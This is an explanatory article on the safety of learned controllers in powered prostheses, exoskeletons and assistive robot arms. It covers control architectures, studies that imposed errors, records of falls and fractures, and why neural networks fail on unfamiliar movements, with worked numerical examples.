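# Safety of learned controllers in prostheses, exoskeletons and other assistive robots

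## How learned controllers work in prostheses and exoskeletons

A powered prosthesis is an artificial limb with a motor in at least one of its joints. A powered exoskeleton is a motorised frame that a person wears over a limb they still have; soft versions made of fabric and cables are called exosuits. Both are assistive robots, as are wheelchair-mounted arms. All of these devices need a controller, which is software that reads the sensors, often hundreds of times a second, and computes what the motors should do next. Engineers have traditionally written the controller's rules by hand. In a learned controller, a neural network trained on data computes either the motor command or an estimate used to determine it.

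### What the wearer depends on

A prosthesis acts in series with the residual limb, while an exoskeleton usually acts in parallel with an intact limb (Tucker, Olivier and colleagues, 2015, *Control strategies for active lower extremity prosthetics and orthotics*). For someone with an above-knee amputation, body weight on that side reaches the ground only through the device, and no muscle crosses the artificial knee to hold it if it starts to buckle. Many artificial knees have no motor that can move the joint. Microprocessor knees such as Ottobock's C-Leg vary their damping (resistance to motion), according to *A Clinical Tuning Framework for Continuous Kinematic and Impedance Control* (2025). A powered knee can also add energy, for instance to help its wearer stand up from a chair.

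An exoskeleton for paralysed legs has to hold the body up and move it, because the wearer may supply no leg force at all. Eve is a self-balancing exoskeleton for people with spinal cord injuries to use at home. Its French maker, Wandercraft, says in *A New Way to Move* that Eve may be used only on flat, dry, smooth surfaces and that a trained attendant must be within reach whenever the wearer walks. The attendant must pass a physical test to show they can support the device if the wearer loses balance.

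Other exoskeletons assist people whose legs work fully or partly, including people recovering from a stroke and, more recently, hikers. If the motor stops, a healthy hiker can still walk, but with extra weight to carry. The word "exoskeleton" has no settled meaning. Tucker and colleagues reserve it for devices that enhance able-bodied people and call the medical ones orthoses, while the US Food and Drug Administration's *TPLC* database defines a powered exoskeleton as a prescription device for paralysed or weakened legs. Recent engineering papers mostly use the word for both kinds of device.

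### What the device can sense

An inertial measurement unit (IMU) is a small chip that measures acceleration and rotation. Software uses these measurements to work out how a thigh or shin is tilted. A joint encoder measures the angle of a joint. Force sensors in the shin, foot or insole measure how hard the device presses on the ground. The current Power Knee, a motorised prosthetic knee made by Össur, has all three types of sensor (Best, Seelhoff and colleagues, 2025, *The clinical effects of the Össur Power Knee*).

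Electrodes on the skin can also pick up the small voltages that accompany a muscle contraction, a technique called electromyography (EMG). This can reveal the wearer's intention before the limb moves. Artificial hands have long relied on EMG. Usually, tensing the muscles that flex the wrist closes the hand, and tensing the opposite group opens it. *Upper limb prostheses* (2026) dates the first commercial hands of this type to 1957. EMG is harder to record in the leg because the socket bears the wearer's weight, sweat collects in it and the residual limb changes volume through the day. All of these disturb the recording, according to *Myoelectric control of robotic lower limb prostheses* (Fleming, Stafford and colleagues, 2021).

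### One reading, three layers

When the wearer of a powered knee comes to a staircase and lifts the thigh, the IMU registers a fast forward rotation. The high level of the controller uses this and other readings to recognise that the wearer is climbing stairs, not walking on the flat or sitting down. The middle level then sets a target for the joint, which can be an angle, a torque or a stiffness. If the target is a stiffness, the motor imitates a spring that pulls the joint towards a resting position. The low level compares the target with the joint's actual state and drives the motor to reduce the difference.

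The standard tool for this last job is a PD (proportional-derivative) controller, which commands a torque in proportion to the error in position and the error in speed:

τ = K<sub>p</sub>(θ<sub>target</sub> − θ) + K<sub>d</sub>(ω<sub>target</sub> − ω)

Here θ is the joint's angle, ω is its speed, and the two K's are gains that the designer sets. With K<sub>p</sub> at 2 newton-metres per degree, a knee that is 10 degrees short of its target gets 20 newton-metres of torque from the first term. The second term reduces that torque if the knee is moving toward the target too fast. The higher the gains, the less the joint yields when the wearer pushes against it.

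Learning is mostly used above this level. *AI in therapeutic and assistive exoskeletons and exosuits* (van der Kooij, van Asseldonk and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, finds that learning is used in control mainly at the high and middle layers.

### Rules written by hand

A finite-state machine divides movement into a few named states, each with its own control law and a rule for leaving it. *Unified Control of a Powered Knee-Ankle Prosthesis* (Sullivan, Cowan and colleagues, 2025) describes one with two states. The controller enters "Contact" when the vertical force on the prosthetic foot rises above 120 newtons, roughly the weight of 12 kilograms, and "No Contact" when the force drops below 80 newtons. The gap between the two thresholds keeps the controller from switching rapidly back and forth when the load hovers around a single value.

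While the foot is on the ground, the knee torque is the sum of three terms. One straightens the knee for climbing or standing up, one flexes it slightly as the calf muscle would late in a step, and one damps the motion so that the knee does not buckle. The straightening term's peak in newton-metres is 1.2 times the knee's bend in degrees when the foot lands. The peak is therefore 72 newton-metres if the foot lands on a stair with the knee bent 60 degrees, and 12 if it lands on flat ground with the knee bent 10 degrees. The leg gives more help on stairs even though the software does not detect them. The formula caps the calf-like term at 5 newton-metres.

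Anyone who reads these rules can predict what the knee will do at a given angle and load, but the controller has to be tuned for each wearer. Sullivan and colleagues spent up to 15 minutes per person adjusting as many as eight parameters by preference, which is relatively little tuning. Older finite-state controllers hold stiffness and damping fixed in each state, and an expert has to set those values and the rules for switching between states for every wearer.

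### A network that estimates gait phase

Many controllers replace the handful of states with a continuous quantity called gait phase, which measures how far the wearer is through the current stride, from 0 percent when a heel strikes the ground to 100 percent when the same heel strikes again. The controller can then look up how much torque to apply at each phase. The simplest way to estimate phase is to divide the time since the last heel strike by the average duration of recent strides, but this estimate becomes inaccurate as soon as the wearer speeds up or hesitates.

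A neural network can estimate the phase more accurately. It is a mathematical function with many adjustable weights, which a training procedure changes until the function's outputs match a set of examples. A network trained on IMU recordings labelled with the true phase can serve as an estimator, the part of a controller that uses sensor readings to infer a quantity the sensors don't measure directly. Van der Kooij and colleagues cite errors of about 2 percent of the stride across walking speeds, and about 5 percent across level ground, stairs, ramps and the transitions between them. In a stride of 1.1 seconds, 5 percent is 55 milliseconds. When one group used such networks to control an exoskeleton's timing, the torque error was 40 percent lower at varying speeds and 63 percent lower on stairs and slopes than with the time-based method.

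The time-based method is a weak baseline, though. Extended Kalman filters, a classical technique that corrects a model's prediction with each new measurement, also reach errors near 2 percent. Van der Kooij and colleagues knew of no direct comparison between these filters and learned estimators. The phase-estimation studies they cite for stairs, ramps and changing speeds included only able-bodied walkers.

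### A network from sensors to torque

An end-to-end network maps sensor readings directly to torque without first estimating activity or phase. A common choice is the temporal convolutional network, which slides small filters along a window of recent readings, so its output reflects how the signals have been changing as well as their latest values. It usually estimates the wearer's joint moment, the turning force that muscles (or a motor) produce about a joint.

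In one hip exoskeleton that van der Kooij and colleagues discuss, a neural network estimated the hip moment across 35 kinds of repetitive movement, using readings from encoders at the hips and IMUs on the pelvis and thighs. A later version, called the task-agnostic controller, added the knee and non-repetitive movements. Both controllers scaled and delayed the estimates before sending them to the motors. The engineers chose the amounts from earlier work, physical insight and pilot tests, so a controller labelled "end-to-end" still includes a step designed by hand. That step may also reduce performance. The hip device reduced the energy used in level walking by 5.4 percent, compared with 19.8 percent for another hip exoskeleton. Van der Kooij and colleagues take this difference to suggest that reproducing the body's own moments may not be the best way to help it.

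Direct mapping works only when the wearer starts the movement and the device adds part of the force. It doesn't work for fully paralysed legs, because there is no movement for the network to use as input.

Besides matching measured moments, a controller can be trained by imitation or reinforcement learning. Imitation learning fits it to recorded demonstrations, such as the paths along which a therapist guided a patient's arm. Reinforcement learning lets the controller act, usually in simulation, scores the outcome and adjusts the controller's weights to favour actions that scored better. One team used reinforcement learning to train a hip exoskeleton controller entirely in simulation, and the controller then reduced the effort of walking for able-bodied people. Another team trained an exoskeleton to recover from a push by stepping, and demonstrated this on the real machine with a test dummy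 inside.

### Why designers want learning

Daily life involves more kinds of movement than anyone can write rules for, and learning is one way to handle that variety. Sullivan and colleagues put the accuracy of the best learned activity classifiers at about 98 percent. If that rate held for every step, a person who takes 3,000 steps a day would face about 60 mistakes daily. They treat this as a reason to avoid classification, and their hand-written controller let three people with amputations walk on level, sloping and uneven ground, go up and down stairs, and sit down and stand up.

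The case for fitting controllers to each user is stronger. In a study of ten stroke survivors, a classifier of reaching and grasping movements scored 96 percent when the researchers fitted it to each person and 83 percent when they pooled everyone's data. Another group used a simple learned model to help tune an exoskeleton's assistance to each wearer during an hour of outdoor walking. People then walked 9 percent faster and used 17 percent less energy over a given distance than in normal shoes. However, *A Deep Learning Framework With Domain Generalization and Few-Shot Learning* (2025) lists the need for correctly labelled recordings from each user as a main limitation of activity classifiers for prosthetic legs. Clinicians also cannot adjust a deep network by hand the way they could adjust a stiffness setting.

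Muscle, soft tissue and the straps between frame and leg are also hard to capture in equations. A network can learn the relation between sensor readings and joint moment without those equations. Reinforcement learning in simulation loses part of this advantage, because developers must first build a simulated wearer.

Best and colleagues came close to a fair comparison of the older and newer styles by testing both on the same Power Knee with seven above-knee amputees. They compared Össur's standard finite-state machine with a phase-based controller that derives joint behaviour from recordings of able-bodied people, though without a neural network. Among the four more mobile participants, toe clearance was about 25 millimetres higher with the phase-based controller than with their own prostheses, and about 13 millimetres higher with Össur's. More clearance should mean fewer trips. But these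 four completed fewer laps of a walk-and-sit test with the phase-based controller than with their own prostheses, probably because it made them come to a full stop before sitting. Participants also found Össur's controller easier to learn. The results show a trade-off, but a study of seven people with a few hours of practice per controller can't establish which is better overall.

### What is learned in devices on sale

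Published evidence suggests that motorised legs use hand-designed control. Fleming and colleagues found in 2021 that both the Power Knee and Ottobock's Empower ankle ran finite-state machines and took no muscle signals, and Best and colleagues describe the latest Power Knee the same way. *Locomotion Decoding (LocoD)* (2026) reports that the motorised legs available to the public detect activity from load cells, pressure sensors and IMUs. Park (2026), in *WillowWood invests in the maker of the Intuy powered knee*, reports new funding for research on a competing device but no release date for a successor.

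Learned control is more established in prosthetic hands. According to *Electromyographically controlled prosthetic wrist improves dexterity and reduces compensatory movements* (2024), commercial arm prostheses with several powered joints have traditionally used pattern recognition. This method trains a classifier, not necessarily a neural network, to tell intended movements apart by their muscle signals. Most commercial arm prostheses have a single powered joint and still use the two-electrode scheme.

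It is less clear how exoskeletons use learned controllers, because companies advertise more than their published technical detail supports. Wandercraft's Eve exoskeleton went on sale in the United States on 17 September 2026. The company advertises "AI-powered self-balancing", and NVIDIA's *Wandercraft Begins Clinical Trials for Physical AI-Powered Personal Exoskeleton* describes it experimenting with a simulator to speed up its reinforcement learning. This is evidence that Wandercraft uses reinforcement learning in development, but it does not establish that a network balances the product in a user's home. Boero (2026) reports in *La pépite française des exosquelettes, Wandercraft, s'offre un pionnier américain* that Wandercraft is buying the American pioneer Ekso Bionics, so the question now concerns more machines.

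Consumer exoskeletons for people with working legs are multiplying fastest. Barr (2026), in *This Hiking Exoskeleton May Actually Help Your Bad Knees, Finally*, found the IFA electronics fair in Berlin "swarmed with exoskeletons". Kotaku's shopping page *The Exoskeleton That Makes You Feel Like Iron Man* (2026) describes a Hypershell model as having AI that adapts to ten types of terrain, and Ascentiz's *World's First Modular Exoskeleton for Walking & Hiking* advertises "AI-Driven Precision". These descriptions could refer to a neural network that computes torque or to a classifier that picks one of ten preset levels. The neural phase estimators, end-to-end networks and simulation-trained controllers with published results are research systems.

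### How much independence is wanted

Medical robotics rates a robot's autonomy on a scale from 0, where it has none, to 5, where it works without a human operator. Van der Kooij and colleagues argue that no exoskeleton should be designed for level 5. For machines that deliver therapy in a clinic, they favor at most level 4, where the device makes decisions under a qualified doctor's supervision. For assistive devices, they favor level 3, where the device proposes what to do and the person chooses or approves.

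Van der Kooij and colleagues add that the wearer should ideally approve without delay or conscious thought. They consider this level already reached in devices that assist working legs, where the wearer in effect approves by moving and objects by pushing against the motor. Devices that carry the whole body have not reached it. The wearer of Eve, for example, still gives instructions through a remote control.

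## When a wrong output becomes a danger to the wearer

An error is a difference between what a controller computes and what it should have computed, such as a gait phase that is 5 percent too high or a stair setting chosen on flat ground. A hazard is a state of the wearer and device that can lead to injury, such as a toe about to catch the ground or a knee bending under load. Harm is the injury. Many errors create no hazard, and people often escape a hazard unharmed, for example by grabbing a rail. Harm can also occur without any error, as when a strap rubs through skin while the motors work correctly.

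Accuracy figures count errors only, so they give no indication of how many of a classifier's daily mistakes would make the wearer stumble.

### The same torque at two moments

Suppose a powered ankle pushes the toes down with a burst of 40 newton-metres for 100 milliseconds. The wearer weighs 80 kilograms and is walking at 1.2 metres per second. Late in stance, the front of the foot is on the ground and the ankle is extending at about 3 radians per second, so the burst does 40 × 3 × 0.1 = 12 joules of work, less than an able-bodied ankle typically does in a push-off. Even if the controller mistakenly adds this burst to a correct push-off and all 12 joules go into forward motion, walking speed rises only to about 1.3 metres per second. The wearer feels a shove but has one foot on the ground and the other landing.

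In mid-swing the foot is in the air. Suppose the foot, shoe and motor together have a moment of inertia (resistance to being turned) of 0.05 kg·m², and that the toe is 15 centimetres in front of the ankle and 2 centimetres above the ground. The burst accelerates the foot at 40 / 0.05 = 800 radians per second squared. The toe touches the ground once the foot has turned by about 0.13 radians, or 8 degrees, which takes

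t = √(2 × 0.13 / 800) ≈ 0.018 seconds.

So the toe hits the ground after 18 milliseconds, while the leg is swinging forward and the other leg is carrying the whole body. By then the motor has done only about 5 joules of work. A burst one-tenth as strong would bring the toe down in 57 milliseconds, still before the burst ends. These times are rough, because a real ankle has friction and its controller may resist the motion. But an error of 4 newton-metres in mid-swing can plausibly trip a wearer who would barely notice an extra 40 newton-metres in late stance.

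Ordinary timing errors are unlikely to shift a push-off into mid-swing. Mid-swing comes about a quarter of a stride after push-off, and learned phase estimators are typically off by only 2 to 5 percent of a stride. A controller would push in mid-swing only if it lost track of the stride or shut the torque off far too late.

### Experiments that imposed errors

NC State's *Researchers Study Impact of Power Prosthetic Failures on Amputees* (2014) describes how Fan Zhang, Ming Liu and Helen Huang studied the effect of timing by programming a powered above-knee prosthesis to make mistakes. Five able-bodied people and two people with above-knee amputations walked on it while it briefly switched to the wrong activity mode. The researchers imposed four types of mistake, varying how long each lasted and when in the stride it occurred. They measured the walkers' balance and asked them how stable they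 felt.

Walkers did not even notice some of the mistakes, particularly short ones and ones that came while the prosthesis carried no weight. Whether a mistake disturbed balance depended on the gait phase and on how much it changed the mechanical work at the knee. This work is the knee's torque multiplied by its angular speed, added up over time:

W = ∫ τ ω dt

The relevant quantity is the difference between W with the mistake and W in a normal stride.

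In the group's pilot, one able-bodied man walked on a treadmill wearing the prosthesis through a bypass adapter, a rigid brace that lets a person with intact legs walk on an artificial one. The controller mistook level walking for standing, climbing a ramp or descending one, in each of five parts of the stride. None of these 15 combinations felt unstable to him when the mistake lasted 100 milliseconds, but six did at 300 milliseconds. Those six included all three mistakes made just after the foot landed and none of those made at the end of swing, as the knee straightened. An energy change of 0.3 joules just after landing was enough to make him feel unstable, while some changes of more than 2 joules shortly before the foot left the ground were not.

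Which errors are dangerous depends on what the knee has to do at that moment. Just after the foot lands, the knee should bend slightly to cushion the impact. If it bends too far, the leg starts to buckle, and if it stays too stiff, the body rises suddenly. As the foot leaves the ground, the main danger is too little bending, because the knee has to bend enough for the toe to clear the ground.

Zhang, Liu and Huang proposed judging recognition algorithms by their "critical errors", the ones that threaten safe and confident walking. This measure is more useful than accuracy, but seven people are too few to establish the threshold for other wearers. Every mistake in these experiments also produced a behaviour that suits some real activity, such as climbing a ramp. The experiments did not test outputs that suit no activity, which a network that maps sensors directly to torque could produce.

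The pilot's mistakes were also short compared with those a real classifier could make. Hu, Rouse and Hargrove (2018), in *Fusion of Bilateral Lower-Limb Neuromechanical Signals Improves Prediction of Locomotor Activities*, put the error rate of the best activity-recognition systems at about 4 percent in live use. These systems typically decide when the foot lands or leaves the ground. A wrong decision at landing could therefore last throughout stance, around 650 milliseconds, more than twice as long as the pilot's longest mistake.

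Errors are much more frequent when the wearer switches activities. Hu and colleagues consider these errors especially destabilising, for instance when the wearer is about to go down stairs. They describe errors during steady walking as harder to anticipate and more frustrating. A test that averages results over a long walk on level ground could therefore miss most of the dangerous cases.

### Wrong or missing help from an exoskeleton

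A wrong mode should matter less in an exoskeleton that only assists working legs. *Locomotion Mode Recognition with Inertial Signals for Hip Joint Exoskeleton* argues that its device is unlikely to cause falls, because the frame moves freely sideways and yields when the wearer pushes against it. The device took 300 to 1,000 milliseconds on average to recognise a change of terrain, so the wearer could get the wrong assistance for most of a stride. The paper predicts that, over long use, such mismatches will make the wearer use more energy and raise the risk of a fall. It bases these claims on the device's design, and nobody has measured how often its wearers fall.

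Too little assistance can also be a hazard. *A new lower limb portable exoskeleton for gait assistance in neurological patients* reports that a sensor in one participant's shoe became disconnected, and the exoskeleton on the other leg then gave less help than intended. The participant lost balance once but did not fall, and the investigators thought the disconnection and the loss of balance were probably related. The controller had followed its rules for the data it had, and the loose connection caused the reduced help. A learned controller depends on its sensors in the same way.

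### Stumbles

The right output can depend on what the wearer is about to do, most clearly during a stumble. Able-bodied people who hit an obstacle early in swing usually lift the foot over it in the same step. If they hit it later in swing, they put the foot down and clear the obstacle with the next step. Most artificial knees cannot bend themselves, so their wearers can rarely lift the foot over. In earlier treadmill experiments, able-bodied people walking at 1.1 metres per second recovered from every trip, while people with above-knee prostheses walking at 0.8 metres per second recovered from 46 percent of trips.

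King, Eveld and colleagues (2026), in *A preliminary study of the efficacy of bimodal versus unimodal stumble recovery*, used hand-written rules to give a powered knee both responses. After sensors detect an impact, the controller tracks the leg's motion for 20 milliseconds and then either bends the knee further or straightens it. The fastest reflexes observed in stumbling people take 60 milliseconds, so the controller selects a response before the wearer can react.

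Three prosthesis users tripped over a 16-kilogram steel block on a treadmill, wearing a harness. The researchers compared the new controller with one that always put the foot down. Over 69 trials, the software detected every impact and raised no false alarms. The results for trips early in swing varied widely from person to person:

| Participant | Recovered, with both responses available | Recovered, with foot always put down |
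|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 50% | 75% |
| 3 | 62.5% | 0% |

Participants 2 and 3 sometimes put the foot down after the knee had begun to lift it. Participant 2 did this seven times and failed to recover in four of those trials. Participant 3 did it twice and failed to recover both times. In all nine cases the controller's response followed its rules. The hazard came from a conflict between the knee's movement and the wearer's, so testing the controller's output alone would not have revealed it.

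King and colleagues found that these mismatches were generally no worse than always putting the foot down, and that the new controller disturbed the trunk less on average. But only one measured difference was statistically significant, in one participant. Everyone practised and completed the tests with the simpler controller first, so some of the improvement may come from experience.

According to *Efficacy of stumble recovery assistance in a knee exoskeleton*, exoskeletons for healthy wearers do not account for stumbles, and their weight, joint stiffness or control could keep the wearer from reacting properly to one. A torque that is correct for walking may be wrong when the foot hits something.

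### Falls and fractures on record

Few injuries in published reports have been traced to a controller's output. Louie, Eng and Lam (2015), in *Gait speed using powered robotic exoskeletons after spinal cord injury*, reviewed 15 studies and found one that described falls from "mechanical programming errors". Two participants had three such falls in total, and an overhead tether caught them. A third participant fell more than ten times because specialised crutches malfunctioned.

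Rodríguez-Fernández, Lobo-Prat and Font-Llagunes (2021), in *Systematic review on wearable lower-limb exoskeletons for gait training in neuromuscular impairments*, describe what appear to be the same events differently. They report that two people fell while starting to walk with forearm crutches and a third fell while moving from sitting to standing, and they seem to attribute only the third fall to programming. The number of falls due to software is therefore unclear, which matters because the study that reported these falls was the only one of the 87 they reviewed in which they found any.

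Fractures can happen without a fall, because bones lose density after a spinal cord injury and standing up puts weight on them again. Spungen, Dematt and colleagues (2024) ran a randomised trial with 161 US veterans, reported in *Exoskeletal-Assisted Walking in Veterans With Paralysis*. One group used only their wheelchairs, and the other also took home a ReWalk exoskeleton for four months. Two people had a heel bone fracture during their initial standing and stepping in the exoskeleton. Neither had fallen, and the X-ray reports suggested that both fractures might have been there already. The researchers added foot X-rays to the screening and saw no further fractures from the device.

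Nine other fractures in the trial were unrelated to the exoskeleton and came from wheelchair falls, transfers between seats and other activities. These fractures don't show that the exoskeleton is safer than a wheelchair, because people spent far less time in it. On average, the exoskeleton group reported using it at home for 86 minutes a week over about eight weeks, or roughly 11 hours in total. Similar shares of the two groups had a serious adverse event of any kind (15.4 percent with the exoskeleton and 16.9 percent without), but with so little use, a moderate extra risk from the device would be hard to detect.

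The trial also excluded many of the people most likely to get hurt. The researchers screened 424 veterans and turned away 210, most often for low bone density. Everyone who took the device home needed a trained companion, and not having one available was the reason in 177 of 403 reports of not using it. The results therefore apply to carefully selected people accompanied by a trained companion.

*Occurrence and Type of Adverse Events* (Bessler, Prange-Lasonder and colleagues, 2020) summarises a review by He and colleagues, who searched published papers and the US Food and Drug Administration's database of device reports for problems with exoskeletons used to walk over ground. They found malfunctions, skin and tissue damage, and two incidents of broken bones. Both fractures were attributed to misalignment, meaning that the exoskeleton's joint did not turn about the same axis as the wearer's.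 A motor can then load the bone sideways even when it produces exactly the commanded torque.

### Skin damage and pain

Milder injuries are much more common. Bessler and colleagues reviewed 50 studies of stationary gait robots, which move the legs of a patient suspended in a harness, usually over a treadmill. The studies covered 985 people and reported more than 169 device-related adverse events. Most affected the skin and soft tissue, followed by muscles, bones and joints. The likely causes were pressure and rubbing at cuffs and harnesses, and robot joints that were misaligned with the patient's.

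Ordinary leg braces also injure people, so comparing an exoskeleton with them is fairer than counting its injuries alone. Rodríguez-Fernández, Lobo-Prat and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized, crossover clinical trial on the safety, feasibility, and usability*, compared the ABLE exoskeleton, which has motors at the knees, with the rigid braces that their ten participants already owned. All ten had complete paralysis of the legs and did ten sessions with each device. The researchers recorded 17 adverse events with the exoskeleton, two of which they considered related to the device, and 31 with the braces, four of which they considered related. There were no falls or fractures.

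The gap between 17 and 31 events is weak evidence that the exoskeleton is safer than braces. Eight of the events with braces were pain in one participant, who had arthritis at the base of the thumb and had asked for harder training. The exoskeleton's two device-related events were chafing in someone who wore shorts and hand pain from leaning on the walker. At least one author is affiliated with the manufacturer. The trial supports the modest claim that this exoskeleton caused no more trouble than braces in a hospital.

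One equipment error in the trial left the exoskeleton too weak to hold the wearer up but caused no harm. Somebody had set the leg supports to the wrong length, so the knees could not straighten fully and the motors could not supply enough torque. The wearer and therapist both felt the weakness, and the exoskeleton still helped the wearer sit down.

### Why the injury record is weak

Only 36 of the 87 studies in the 2021 review by Rodríguez-Fernández and colleagues gave any information on adverse effects. Five of the 15 studies that Louie and colleagues reviewed did not mention whether any had occurred. Studies that don't mention adverse effects may have had none, or may not have recorded them. The reports that do exist can be vague. Bessler and colleagues could say only that the events they counted had affected between 79 and 124 patients. They also noted that Europe had no working equivalent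 of the US database.

Supervision also hides hazards. Every study in Louie and colleagues' review used an overhead tether or close guarding. A tether can turn a fall into a brief loss of balance, which researchers may not report as an adverse event. Supervision protects participants, but it makes the results a poor guide to what would happen at home without it.

The trials are also small. In the ABLE trial, ten participants completed 99 sessions with the exoskeleton without a fall. When no falls occur in n independent sessions, the upper 95 percent confidence limit on the fall rate is about 3/n, which here is 3 percent per session. At that rate, someone who did one such session a day would fall about once a month. Sessions by the same person are not independent, so the real uncertainty is larger.

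The most serious gap in the evidence on learned controllers is that few of these devices had one. All 25 exoskeletons in the 2021 review used fixed thresholds to detect gait phases and start steps, so the same input always led to the same output. A trained network usually has that property too, but its thresholds can't be read directly. The record therefore shows reasonably well how straps, weak bones and misaligned joints injure people, but it contains almost no evidence about how often a neural network's mistakes do, and a low injury count in older devices can't supply that evidence.

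### Hands and robot arms

A wrong output from a prosthetic hand will seldom make the wearer fall, unless the hand is gripping a rail. The danger depends mainly on what the hand is holding. A hand that opens by mistake can spill boiling water, and one that fails to open can leave the wearer unable to let go of a hot pan or a closing door. The same command can be harmless over a table and dangerous on a ladder, because neither an open nor a closed hand is safe in every situation.

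With a robot arm that feeds or dresses someone, the main hazard is contact force. Suppose the arm holds its position like a spring with a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre, and the controller commands a spoon position 3 centimetres too far forward. If nothing is in the way, the error does no damage. If the person's mouth is in the way and does not move, the spoon presses on it with up to 1,000 × 0.03 = 30 newtons, about the weight of 3 kilograms. With a tenth of the stiffness, the same error produces at most 3 newtons. Designers can therefore reduce the danger by making the arm less stiff, without making the controller more accurate, although a softer arm positions the spoon less precisely.

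The safety of robot-assisted dressing is harder to judge, because the robot's arm pulls cloth along the skin for many seconds. Bessler and colleagues point out that research on safe limits has concentrated on collisions between people and robots. For continuous contact, they found no agreed safe range for pressing or rubbing forces, and few reliable ways to measure rubbing forces.

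## Why networks fail on movements they were not trained on

A learned controller in a leg device usually works from a window of recent sensor readings. If 25 signals arrive 200 times a second and the window lasts half a second, the network's input is a list of 2,500 numbers. An unseen input is a window unlike any in the training set. Machine-learning papers call this out-of-distribution data. To make "unlike" precise, engineers choose a measure of distance d between windows and a limit r, and count a new window x as unseen if

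min<sub>i</sub> d(x, x<sub>i</sub>) > r

where the x<sub>i</sub> are the training windows. They could, for instance, set r so that it covers 99 percent of windows from people left out of training who are doing the trained activities.

Checking the range of each sensor separately can miss inputs that the network never saw in training. In steady walking, the thigh swings through the vertical at high speed and comes to rest only at the front and back of its swing. When a person stands still, the thigh is vertical and at rest. Each of these readings occurs in steady walking, but never both at once, so standing still is an unseen input for a network trained only on steady walking.

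When a sensor drops out or the wearer does something unfamiliar, the network still makes a prediction and the device acts on it. *Uncertainty-Aware Ankle Exoskeleton Control* (2025) describes this as a major problem with learned exoskeleton controllers. The prediction may be right, but the training gives no reason to expect that.

### Where unseen inputs come from

The most obvious source of unseen inputs is a new activity, such as crawling under a table. Switching between two familiar activities can also produce an unseen input, because the input window holds the end of one and the start of the other. Transitions are common. *Task-agnostic exoskeleton control via biological joint moment estimation* (Molinaro, Scherpereel and colleagues, 2024) cites a finding that the median bout of walking lasts four steps, so half of a median bout is transition if the first step is a start and the last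 is a stop.

A new wearer can produce inputs unlike the network's training data, even during a familiar activity. *Whole-Body Motion Guided Reference Generation for Uncertainty-Aware Compliant Assistance* (2026) trained a network to predict how an exoskeleton should move next. The network's average error was 36 percent higher when it trained only on a limited set of real recordings than when earlier training stages added simulated data. The paper attributes this to large differences between users within the same task. A stroke or a weak muscle group changes gait further, and few patients can tolerate long recording sessions. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) therefore train controllers on simulated people walking, some with deliberately weakened muscles.

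Sensor readings change too. If a strap slips and an IMU turns by 15 degrees, every thigh angle it measures is off by 15 degrees. Muscle signals from skin electrodes are even less stable.

The device itself is another source. An exoskeleton that pushes the hip changes how the hip moves, and its sensors then measure the altered motion. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance*, a survey, point out that this two-way coupling makes sensing and control depend on each other. Suppose a controller supplies a fraction k of the moment it estimates, and the estimate wrongly includes the motor's own torque. If the muscles produce m and the motor produces a, then a = k(m + a), which gives

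a = km / (1 − k).

With k at 0.2, the motor supplies 25 percent of the muscles' moment instead of the intended 20 percent. With k at 0.5, it supplies twice the intended amount, and as k approaches 1, the torque grows without limit. Subtracting the motor's torque from the estimate removes this error, but the motor still changes the wearer's gait, which a network trained on unassisted walking has not seen.

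### A network small enough to work by hand

The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is one of the most common building blocks of neural networks. It passes on a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero, written max(0, z). Take a network with two such units that decides how far a prosthetic knee should bend (y) from how far the thigh is raised in front of the vertical (x), both in degrees:

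h<sub>1</sub> = max(0, x − 10)

h<sub>2</sub> = max(0, x − 40)

y = 5 + 1.5h<sub>1</sub> + 0.5h<sub>2</sub>

Suppose the training data covered thigh angles from 10 to 60 degrees, from short steps to steep stairs.

| Thigh angle x | h<sub>1</sub> | h<sub>2</sub> | Knee bend y | In the training range? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 0 | 20 | Yes |
| 40 | 30 | 0 | 50 | Yes |
| 60 | 50 | 20 | 90 | Yes |
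| 110 | 100 | 70 | 190 | No |

The network's outputs are sensible up to a thigh angle of 60 degrees. When the wearer sits down and pulls the thigh towards the chest to tie a shoe, the angle rises to 110 degrees and the network outputs a knee bend of 190 degrees. A human knee can bend only to roughly 150 degrees, where the calf meets the back of the thigh.

Each ReLU puts one bend in the graph of y against x, here at 10 and 40 degrees. Past the last bend the graph is a straight line, regardless of what the knee needs. A large network has many more bends, but still finitely many, so along any straight path far enough from the data its output either levels off or keeps changing at a constant rate. Clipping the output at 150 degrees would prevent the impossible command, but the controller would still drive a seated person's knee to its limit.

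A network's confidence estimate can be just as misleading. Suppose the same h<sub>1</sub> feeds a classifier that separates stairs from level ground, with a score s = 0.1h<sub>1</sub> − 2 and a probability of stairs equal to 1 / (1 + e<sup>−s</sup>). At 60 degrees, the highest thigh angle in training, the score is 3 and the probability is 95 percent. At 110 degrees, when the person is sitting down, the score is 8 and the probability of stairs is 99.97 percent, higher than at any angle in training.

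### A test on 28 activities

Real controllers use more sensors and far more training data than this. Molinaro and colleagues, who developed the task-agnostic controller mentioned earlier, ran one of the broadest tests of such a controller on new movements. Their exoskeleton weighed about 7 kilograms and could apply up to 15 newton-metres at each hip and knee. A temporal convolutional network estimated the wearer's joint moments from encoders, IMUs and pressure-sensing insoles. The researchers calculated reference values for these moments from film of markers on the body and ground forces measured with force plates.

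The training data came from fifteen able-bodied people, mostly in their twenties. They did 28 activities in 66 variants, including running, tug of war and fast sideways cuts. Ten wore the device with its motors off, and then with hand-designed assistance for 46 of the variants. The other five wore it while it was controlled by a preliminary network trained on data from the first ten, so the final training set included some of the gait changes the device causes. The network estimated the total moment at each joint, and the software then subtracted the motor's measured torque.

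Because such recordings are expensive, the researchers looked for the activities most worth recording. Using an earlier dataset from 12 people, they started with level walking and repeatedly added whichever activity most reduced the error on the others. Seven activities gave more than 95 percent of the total improvement. After walking, the most useful was standing still in various poses, which supplied input that steady walking never produces. Nineteen activities brought the average error within 5 percent of the error with all 28, so the final network used those 19. The nine left for testing included squatting and stepping up.

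Ten people then tested the network. Three had taken part earlier, so the researchers retrained a separate network for each of them without that person's data. The measure of accuracy was R², the share of the variation in the true moment that the estimate accounts for:

R² = 1 − Σ(true − estimate)² / Σ(true − mean)²

An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the predictions are no better than always guessing the mean. R² averaged 0.83 across all 28 activities and both joints.

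| Activities | People | Hip R² | Knee R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetitive, such as walking and running | 10 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Spring-like, such as squatting and jumping | 10 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
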